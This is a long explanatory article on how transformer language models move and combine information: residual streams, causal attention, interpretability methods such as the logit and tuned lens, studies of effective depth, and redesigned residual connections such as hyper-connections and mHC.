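# How information flows and combines inside transformers: residual streams, causal attention and trained weights

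## The parts of a transformer and two meanings of "causal"

A transformer is a type of neural network and the dominant design for large language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT series, which process text from left to right and predict each piece from the pieces before it.

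In 2015 researchers working on images introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This let them train much deeper networks. A team at Google used the same method in 2017 when it built the first transformer, for machine translation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the equations of very small transformers in a form that lets researchers trace what each part contributes. Much of the current vocabulary for the insides of transformers comes from that paper.

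### From a phrase to its next word

Before the network processes any text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with its index number. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "Thanks for all the", which a model might continue with "fish". The four words become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

Each number picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. Row 5 is always the starting vector for "thanks", whatever text surrounds it. The vector's length is the model's width, $d$, which was 512 in the original transformer and is in the tens of thousands in large models. The network also needs information about word order. The simplest method is to add a second learned vector for each position, but many models include position information in the attention step instead.

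The four vectors then pass up through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer has two working parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the running vector at that token. This running vector is the residual stream. For one layer:

$$\hat{h} = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$
$$h_{\text{next}} = \hat{h} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}))$$

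Norm stands for normalisation. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. This keeps the numbers in a range where training works.

Attention is the only part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. Each head multiplies the vector at each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At position $i$, it scores each token $j$ it may attend to by $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. If a head at "the" gives weight 0.8 to "Thanks", the value vector of "Thanks" is multiplied by 0.8 in the sum.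 A final matrix converts the result back to width $d$. Elhage and colleagues divided each head into two separable parts, which they named the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what information it moves from them.

The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to width $d$. The entries of the long middle vector are the MLP's neurons.

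After the top layer, the model normalises the vector at "the" once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The program running the model picks a token, perhaps "fish", appends it to the text, and repeats the process with five tokens.

Current models vary the parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions several examples, including Llama 3, whose heads share some keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3, which replaces the single MLP with many "experts" and runs only a few of them for each token. The plan described above still applies to these models.

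All the matrices in this account are weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. The proportions in which a head mixes its values are also activations, even though people call them "attention weights". Two prompts produce different attention patterns with the same query and key matrices. In an experiment, a researcher can therefore change an activation on one run without changing the trained model.

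### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer's computation can be laid out as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_i^0$ for the embedding. Attention carries information from $h_i^{\ell}$ to $h_j^{\ell+1}$ whenever $i \leq j$. Because each layer repeats this step, a cell can influence another within a single pass only if the second is in a higher row and is in the same column or one further right.

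Suppose someone alters the vector at "for" after layer 2 of a four-layer model. These are the cells that could change as a result:

| | Thanks | for | all | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 2 | no | altered | no | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Embedding | no | no | no | no |

The column for "Thanks" doesn't change because it lies to the left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens never change, so software can store them and reuse them for each new token instead of reprocessing the text so far.

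The "no" entries under "all" and "the" are less obvious. By the time a model generates a new token, it has already computed the top-layer vectors for all the earlier ones, but the lower layers at the new position can't access them. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a weakness of the design. Information from the top layer can return to the lower layers only through the chosen token, which enters at the bottom of the next column. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, which is very little compared with a vector of several thousand numbers.

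Tirosh and colleagues tested the effect of this on a task where the model must follow a series of shuffles of five objects and give the final order. A two-layer transformer trained for a long time handled up to 6 shuffles but was at chance from 12 on. They then trained a two-layer model, with a small added module, that passed its full output distribution to the next position. This model solved every length in the training range, which went up to 16 shuffles. The number of layers limits how many steps in a row an ordinary transformer can do in one pass, however long the text.

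### "Causal" as a rule and "causal" as a finding

The word "causal" in "causal attention" comes from engineering, where a causal system is one whose output depends only on present and past inputs. In a transformer, the causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every token after the current one before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed because, during training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text simultaneously. Without the mask, it could copy each next token from the text.

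The other meaning of "causal" concerns the effect of an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes causal effects in terms borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One replaces an activation $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, written $do(h := \tilde{h})$, runs the rest of the computation as usual, and compares the new output with the original.

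Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. A researcher may find that the activations at some layer predict refusal very well. This is only a correlation, since another concept encoded in an earlier layer could drive both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. The researcher could also ask what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often gather evidence for one of these claims but state a stronger one in their conclusions.

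The mask settles some causal questions without an experiment. For example, it guarantees that no change to "the" can alter any vector at "for". But it doesn't determine what effect, if any, the connections it allows have.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) gave three 32-layer models questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at "Italy" with the vectors at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower or middle layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in roughly the top third. The later tokens could still attend to the swapped vectors in the layers above, and the mask and weights were unchanged. The likely explanation, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz favour, is that the later tokens' vectors already contained the necessary information about the country by that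 point.

Upper connections that have no effect on one task may be essential for another. When a mathematics model added single-digit numbers, skipping attention in the upper layers reduced its performance to chance, regardless of the layer where the skipping began.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems and skipped one layer at a time, only at the earlier tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected the computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. When they skipped the same layers at all tokens, the model's predictions suffered about as much as from skipping early layers. So these layers strongly affect the computation above them in their own column of the grid, but hardly affect the columns to the right.

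A large attention weight does not guarantee an effect either. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes heads that place most of their weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. These heads add almost nothing to the residual stream, although their attention patterns would suggest a strong link.

### Features and superposition

Researchers usually describe what a transformer's vectors represent in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a recognisable property, such as "this text is in French" or "this request calls for a refusal". How far a vector extends along that direction measures how strongly the property is present, and pushing the vector further that way should make the model behave as if the property were stronger. This is an approximation, because some properties seem to need a more complicated shape than a single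 direction.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these extra directions to encode many more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between the features. There is pressure to do this because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have about 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream. Superposition would explain why researchers often find single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because such neurons can also arise in networks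 that have enough room for all their features.

### What "integrative" means

A process is integrative, in the plain sense, when it combines several sources and the effect of changing one depends on the others. For example, raising $a$ by one adds $b$ to $a \times b$, so you can't state the contribution of $a$ separately from $b$. The sum $3a + 2b$ is not integrative in this sense, because raising $a$ by one adds three whatever $b$ is.

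The second kind is common in language. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. The adjective doesn't settle this by itself, since in "The truck didn't enter the tunnel because it was too wide", "it" refers to the first noun, the truck. A decoder-only model has an extra difficulty. The mask keeps the vector at "it" identical in the "tired" and "wide" versions of the chicken sentence at every layer, so the model has to combine the nouns with the adjective at the adjective's position or later.

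One can ask whether information is integrated in a single vector, across a set of components, or in the whole system, and the answers may differ. A vector may carry information about two earlier tokens in separate directions even though nothing has combined it yet.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how a model assembles a word from its fragments, includes a case where the level of analysis matters. The experimenters replaced the outputs of individual heads in one early layer and measured how much of a gap this closed. One head alone closed 17% of the gap, and two others as a pair closed 7%. Replacing all three together closed 39%, well over the 24% sum of the separate effects. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output, and their outputs are simply added to the residual stream. The joint dependence must therefore come from what later parts of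 the network do with that sum, and it would not show up in an examination of only the vector just after those heads.

Whether the system as a whole is integrated depends largely on what integration means, and the formal measures define it differently. If integration requires parts that influence each other in both directions, a single pass has none between cells of the grid, because influence runs only upwards and to the right. When the model generates text, its output comes back as input, creating a loop that runs through one token at a time.

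## The residual stream: how layers add to a shared vector

Most current language models are "pre-norm": normalisation applies only to what each part of a layer reads, and the residual stream itself passes on unnormalised. With $a_\ell$ for the attention output of layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for its MLP output, the two-step update for a layer shortens to

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Applying this rule from the first layer to the last turns the final vector into one long sum:

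$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The attention output is itself a sum of one vector per head. The matrix that converts the heads' results back to full width consists of one block per head, and Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products is equivalent to multiplying the concatenated results by the whole matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the vector at the top of any column is the sum of 1,057 vectors: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

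This form lets researchers measure any linear property of the final vector term by term. It also shows that distant layers are directly linked. A part in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote, even if no layer in between used it. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives the strength of that link, known as a virtual weight.

But the sum only describes a completed run, and its terms are not independent. The MLP output $m_{20}$ is a nonlinear function of the stream at layer 20, which contains everything the layers below have added. If the head in layer 3 had produced something else, $m_{20}$ would probably have been different too. Subtracting a head's term from the finished sum therefore removes only its direct contribution, whereas switching the head off and running the model again also lets the outputs of later layers change.

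### Splitting a logit into contributions

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's direction in the unembedding matrix. Direct logit attribution takes the same dot product with each component's contribution to the final vector, to measure how much that component raised or lowered the logit.

Suppose the stream has only two entries. The embedding is $(1, 0)$, a head writes $(0, 2)$, an MLP writes $(-1, 1)$, and the token's readout direction is $(1, 1)$. Their contributions to the token's logit are 1, 2 and 0, in that order. These add up to 3, which is also the dot product of the final vector $(0, 3)$ with $(1, 1)$. The head appears to account for two thirds of the logit and the MLP for none.

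Many models normalise the final vector by dividing it by its root mean square. For $(0, 3)$ this is $\sqrt{(0 + 9)/2} \approx 2.12$, so the logit is $3/2.12 \approx 1.41$. Without the head, and with the MLP's output held fixed, the final vector is $(0, 1)$. Its root mean square is 0.71, so the logit is again $1/0.71 \approx 1.41$. The logits are equal because the head changed only the vector's length, and normalisation removes that difference.

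| Component | Output | Raw contribution | Contribution with the divisor fixed at 2.12 | Full logit minus logit without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Head | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.94 | 0 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

The MLP has a raw contribution of zero, yet the logit would be 1.90 without it because removing the MLP changes the divisor. The last column includes this change and shows each component's direct effect. The fourth column keeps the divisor from the original run, as direct logit attribution does. Its values add up to the logit, unlike the direct effects.

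Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem, but it is also large in practice. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the direct effect. They then replaced the varying divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, training the model a little after each replacement. The difference in the resulting model was zero.

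Removing the varying divisor raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by only about 0.03 to 0.1 across GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so these models can work with a fixed divisor after further training. The varying divisor complicates analysis throughout the model, because each component changes the scale at which almost every later component reads the stream.

The change of scale also hides part of the effect of removing a component. Removing a head usually shortens the stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the other terms grow. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, this change made up for around 30% of the head's effect, averaged across many layers, although the measurements were noisy. Later layers may also respond. *The Hydra Effect*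 (2023) describes cases where removing one attention layer made another compensate for it. It also describes late MLP layers that lowered the score of the most likely token. A large positive contribution from one head may therefore partly cause a negative contribution elsewhere.

### How far the stream resembles a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The comparison fits the additive design well, but is less apt when many components need the same space.

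A head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can avoid interfering by using separate parts. But Llama 3.1 8B has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and heads of 128, so the 32 heads of a single layer would fill the stream if each had its own part. The other 31 layers and all the MLPs therefore have to share those parts.

Layers can only add to the stream, so what one layer adds stays there until a later component reads it and adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained weights. Some MLP neurons read from one direction and wrote in nearly the opposite one, and some heads attended mainly to their own token and added the negative of much of what they read there.

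*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documents erasure during runs of a small four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. It measures how much of the output $b$ of one first-layer head remains in the stream $a$ at each later point, using the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$. A value of 1 means the whole output is still there. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped close to 0 at the third layer's attention step. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to $b$ and together removed about 91% of it.

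To check that these six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues removed the first head's output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run, so most of the erasing depended on the six heads reading that output.

This can make the results of direct logit attribution badly misleading. The first head's output happened to line up with the readout directions for a few tokens, including "bottom". After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", and attribution credited a good share of that prediction to the head. But when the experimenters fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution was the same. The head was adding roughly the same vector whatever the text, and later heads were removing most of it.

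That is one head in one small model. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream it was added to. After the first few layers, the two pointed partly in opposite directions through much of the first half of the network, which would fit widespread erasing. In the second half they pointed the same way, as if the layers were strengthening what was already there. Csordás and colleagues warn that this reading may not hold if features share directions in superposition. A layer that erases one feature while writing another would also look like pure erasure, because a new feature at right angles to the stream doesn't affect the measurement.

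Normalisation also makes the residual stream less like an ordinary communication channel, where senders can avoid interfering with each other by using different frequencies. If a component writes a very long vector to the stream, normalisation shrinks everything else that later layers read, even if no other component uses that vector's direction.

### Reading the stream before it reaches the top

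Since every layer adds to the same vector, one can apply the unembedding matrix partway up to see which next token the vector favours so far. This method, the logit lens, dates from 2020:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Decoding the residual stream at an intermediate layer leaves out everything the later layers add to the sum. In GPT-2, the decoded distributions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

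The logit lens often fails in other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows a sample text on which the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

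Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, the later terms of the sum are not zero on average, so leaving them out gives the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. Second, the way the stream encodes information changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two entries with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from that layer on.

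Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The offset approximates the average of the missing terms, and the matrix converts the layer's encoding into the final layer's. Training adjusts only the offset and matrix, with the model frozen, to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted better at every depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss in performance, so most of the drift is gradual.

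Because the lens is trained to predict the final output, it can rely on information in the vector that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and removing them from the model's own vectors. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output, which is some evidence that the lens generally relies on information the model uses, but doesn't confirm that any particular reading does. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both lenses to measure how accessible a prediction is at a given depth, and warns that they don't identify the layers that compute it.

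#### From the current token to the next one

A vector in the stream starts as the embedding of the current token and must end up predicting the next one. In many models the embedding and unembedding use the same table, so the logit lens can show both the current token and the predicted one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the lens to the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on a text containing "musical chord into the intensities". The vector at "chord" decoded to "chord" up to layer 9. For most of the next eight layers it decoded to "itself", which is neither the current token nor the next. From layer 18 on it decoded to "into", the correct next token.

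Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the switch from current to next token happened around layer 17 on average, about two thirds of the way up. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar switch at somewhat different depths. Tokens in the same sentence can switch at different layers, and the boundary is not sharp.

This also suggests another interpretation of one of the logit lens's failures. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token through more than half the layers. They reasonably counted this against the lens, since it is meant to show the model's predictions. But the original embedding is a term in the sum at every layer, and a vector that still resembles it will decode to the input token. The layers where the lens outputs nothing sensible are harder to interpret. The vector there may contain information that doesn't translate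 simply into a vocabulary item, which the lens would miss because it outputs only vocabulary items.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the path to the prediction as "Guess-then-Refine". In several open models, the top predictions decoded from early layers were mostly very common tokens, and later layers replaced them with ones that suited the context. Gupta and colleagues interpret the common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes for lack of context. A more modest explanation is that a lens trained to match the final output will favour common tokens whenever the vector contains little that predicts the next one, because common tokens are the most likely to be correct. The pattern would then show when useful information arrives, but not that the model had guessed anything beforehand.

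### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

The additive update rule allows a deep network to work in stages, with each layer combining the results of earlier ones. It also allows the layers to make many small, largely separate corrections to the same prediction.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the evidence suggests that layers in the upper half make corrections. Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each layer's output relative to the stream. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The architecture itself causes some decline. Every part reads a normalised input, so at the start of training all parts write vectors of about the same expected length, while the stream gets longer as these vectors are added. Training could compensate by enlarging the later weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages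 this. These effects don't explain why the drop is so sudden.

The skipping experiments also measured how much skipping a layer changed the outputs of the layers above it. For layers in the second half, the change was small, even though these layers matter to the prediction at their own token. Most of that influence therefore goes straight to the final vector, not through other layers' computations. Consistent with this, the logit lens distribution began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers stopped influencing each other.

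Csordás and colleagues found that a model's "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. If models worked in stages, harder problems should need more of them. They also trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a large Qwen model from those of a small one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the large model were a stretched version of the small one.

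These samples are small, with ten mathematics problems for most of the measurements and 20 examples per difficulty level for the depth score, but a larger comparison had similar results. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed about the same at every size. It did not increase for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that models with this training reason better because they produce more text, not because they use deeper computation for each token.

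*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to many similar layers averaging out each other's errors. We would expect this proportion from averaging, because the mean squared error of an average of $n$ independent estimates falls as $1/n$. Extra layers could therefore keep improving a model without adding more stages to its computation.

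However, when Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, so the additive design doesn't prevent layers from working in stages. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task with precisely controlled difficulty, and the results depended on the training. Models that had to keep their general language ability did not reach plausible answers any earlier on easy problems, though they did begin combining information in lower layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the apparent importance of a layer varies considerably with the task, the model and how performance is scored. Together, the studies support a claim about how pretrained models usually predict the next token,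 but they don't show that the upper layers are dispensable.

#### What happens to a small change

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that describes how small changes to the layer's input change its output. Column $j$ gives the change in every output entry per unit change in input entry $j$. For a residual layer, the Jacobian equals the identity matrix plus the effect of attention and the MLP. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

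In Llama's early layers, the input directions that a layer amplified most barely overlapped with the output directions of the amplified changes. The overlap was 0.04 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 29, on a scale where 1 is full overlap and unrelated directions score about 0.016. The upper layers pass a change on in much the same direction because the identity matrix makes up more of their Jacobian, which fits the small relative outputs that Csordás and colleagues saw in those layers.

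Multiplying the Jacobians together shows how a small change at the bottom affects the vector at the top. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised each product by its effective rank, which counts how many directions come through with comparable strength. A product that stretches four directions equally and eliminates the rest has an effective rank of 4. The effective rank was about 436 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama's top layer alone, and 6.7 for all 32 layers in sequence. In OLMo, the full product's effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so training produces most of the narrowing.

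Fernando and Guitchounts treat this number as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the logits. The measurement can't support a claim that strong. They ran each layer on a single token's vector, which leaves out everything attention brings in from other tokens. Effective rank also weights directions by squared strength, so a direction stretched a tenth as much as another counts only a hundredth as much.

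Weak directions can matter a great deal. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the key and value matrices of two small models to half their rank, which kept over 95% of the squared strength. The share of generated tokens that matched the original model's output fell from 100% to at most 15%. These were different matrices, but the result is a good reason to be wary of treating weak directions as empty.

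### What a full row of vectors determines

Within a forward pass, only the residual vectors pass from one layer to the next. Qasim and colleagues formalize this for pre-norm transformers, showing that the next-token probabilities are a deterministic function of the residual vectors at all positions in any one layer, which make up one complete row of the grid.

They illustrate it with two prompts, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". They ran a small model on the second prompt and replaced all its residual vectors at one layer with those from the first, repeating this for each layer. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities as when it ran on the first prompt. Replacing a whole row of vectors must have this effect because the layers above receive nothing else, but replacing only part of a row need not, which is why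 Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's swap at "Italy" had no effect in the upper layers.

The KV cache stores the keys and values of past tokens and takes up much of the memory in long conversations. Each head computes both from the normalised residual vector at its own layer, using fixed weights and, for the key, a rotation that depends on the token's position. The cache therefore contains no information beyond the residual vectors. In five models with ordinary attention, keys and values recomputed from those vectors matched the stored ones bit for bit. A sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, has 29 layers in which a token can attend only to a recent window of text. Recomputing the keys in those layers also requires the token's position within the window.

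What software would have to store in place of the cache depends on how much work it is willing to repeat:

- **One vector per token per layer.** A single multiplication then recovers each key or value. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual vector has 2,560 entries, but the keys and values of one layer have only 2,048, so this would take more memory than the cache.
- **One vector per token from the bottom of the stack.** The software must then rerun every layer over all the past tokens, including attention. At the very bottom the vector is just the token's embedding, so the text itself is enough.

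The residual stream vectors at a middle layer, one for each token so far, are enough to determine the next token but not to continue generating after it. The new token starts at the first layer and has to attend to the earlier tokens in the lower layers too. The keys and values it needs there generally can't be recovered from the middle-layer vectors.

Qasim and colleagues write that a single residual vector per token is enough for all the layers. They say this would cut Gemma's memory use from 136 kilobytes per token to 5 and require one matrix multiplication per token per layer. Their proof is sound, but the memory figure applies to the second arrangement and the computation figure to the first, so the proof doesn't show that both savings can be achieved together.

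## What happens when the residual connection is redesigned

The plain residual sum gives every earlier output a weight of one, so layer 30 can't turn down everything layer 12 wrote or turn up everything layer 3 wrote. It can only read particular directions in the sum, which works badly if other layers have written to the same ones. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the early outputs as still present in the sum but no longer "individually addressable". *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, adds that the sum grows in proportion to depth, so later layers must write larger vectors to have the same influence.

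*DeepCrossAttention* (Heddes, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tried to demonstrate this dilution with a toy network of ten linear layers, each able to write in only three directions, trained to reproduce a 100-entry input. The network still made errors after 100,000 examples with ordinary residual connections, but reached a tiny error after 1,000 when it used learned weights on the earlier outputs. However, the ordinary network could solve this task perfectly if every layer output zero, because the input would then pass straight through, so the result is evidence of slow training rather than lost information.

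Comparisons between full language models with and without a redesigned connection are more informative.

### Several streams in parallel

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones, usually four. If the streams are the rows of a matrix $X_l$, one attention or MLP step becomes

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + w_l\,F_l(r_l^\top X_l)$$

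The read weights $r_l$ combine the streams into one vector of normal width, which the attention or MLP step $F_l$ processes. The write weights $w_l$ determine how much of the output each stream receives, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary residual update. All streams start as copies of the embedding, and the model sums them after the last layer.

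Training sets these weights, and in the "dynamic" version they also depend on the current vectors, so they differ from token to token. The extra arithmetic is tiny because attention and the MLP still process only one vector per token.

Zhu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 2.811. Models with dynamic hyper-connections had losses of 2.819 with one stream, 2.802 with two, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. Adjustable connection strengths therefore lowered the loss only when the model had at least two streams.

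The researchers also calculated how much each layer's output contributed to the input of each later layer. Layers relied mostly on the few layers just below them and on some at the very bottom. The embedding contributed to most layers' inputs but not to the final vector. The connection weights can remove it without any layer having to erase it. Many attention outputs in the lower layers contributed little beyond the next few layers, although a standard residual connection would have carried them to the top.

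#### Keeping the mixing stable

A signal from the bottom of the network passes through every mixing matrix on its way up. If the rows of each matrix sum to 1.1, a vector that all the streams share grows by 10% at each step and is about 2,000 times as long after 80 steps. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek found gains of this order, with peaks near 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model whose loss rose suddenly around training step 12,000.

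Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every $H_l$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't produce a stream longer than the longest old one. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds at any depth.

To obtain such a matrix, the software makes all entries positive, then rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, and the largest gain across the network was about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) gets an exact result by averaging permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams.

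In the 27B comparison, the mHC model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. It scored 51.0 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model and 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections. The method has since been used in large production models, including the series that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

Repeated averaging also makes the streams more alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% of the other's, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at each step, and only about 1% of the original difference remains after 20 steps. *cmHC* (2026) presents this as a trade-off, because too much mixing makes the streams indistinguishable and too little isolates them. Trained models seem to do little mixing. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found mixing matrices close to the identity matrix, which leaves each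 stream unchanged.

#### Which part produces the gain

Xie and colleagues tested the components of hyper-connections by adding them one at a time. Mixing information between streams lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights increased the reduction to 0.025, and adding write weights increased it to 0.027. They concluded that mixing between streams matters most.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*. They trained models with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.678, mHC had 1.659, and mHC with no mixing had 1.660. Learned read and write weights without mixing performed about as well as mHC, and so did unconstrained mixing with fixed read and write weights.

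Either component can therefore supply most of the gain. When a test adds them one at a time, most of the gain will appear with whichever comes first, and Xie and colleagues added mixing first.

Zhang and colleagues' design, SimpleHC, has no mixing and calculates the read and write weights for four steps at once. It added 2.4% to training time at the largest width they tested. mHC needs less than 1% more arithmetic, but their implementation of it added 7% to 27% to training time because the hardware spends time moving the wider streams in and out of memory.

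### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi Team's design drops the running sum. Each layer attends to the outputs of earlier layers at the same token, much as a head attends to earlier tokens:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i))}{\sum_j \exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j))}$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$ (counting attention and MLP steps as separate layers), and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The weights sum to one, so $h_l$ is an average and doesn't grow with depth.

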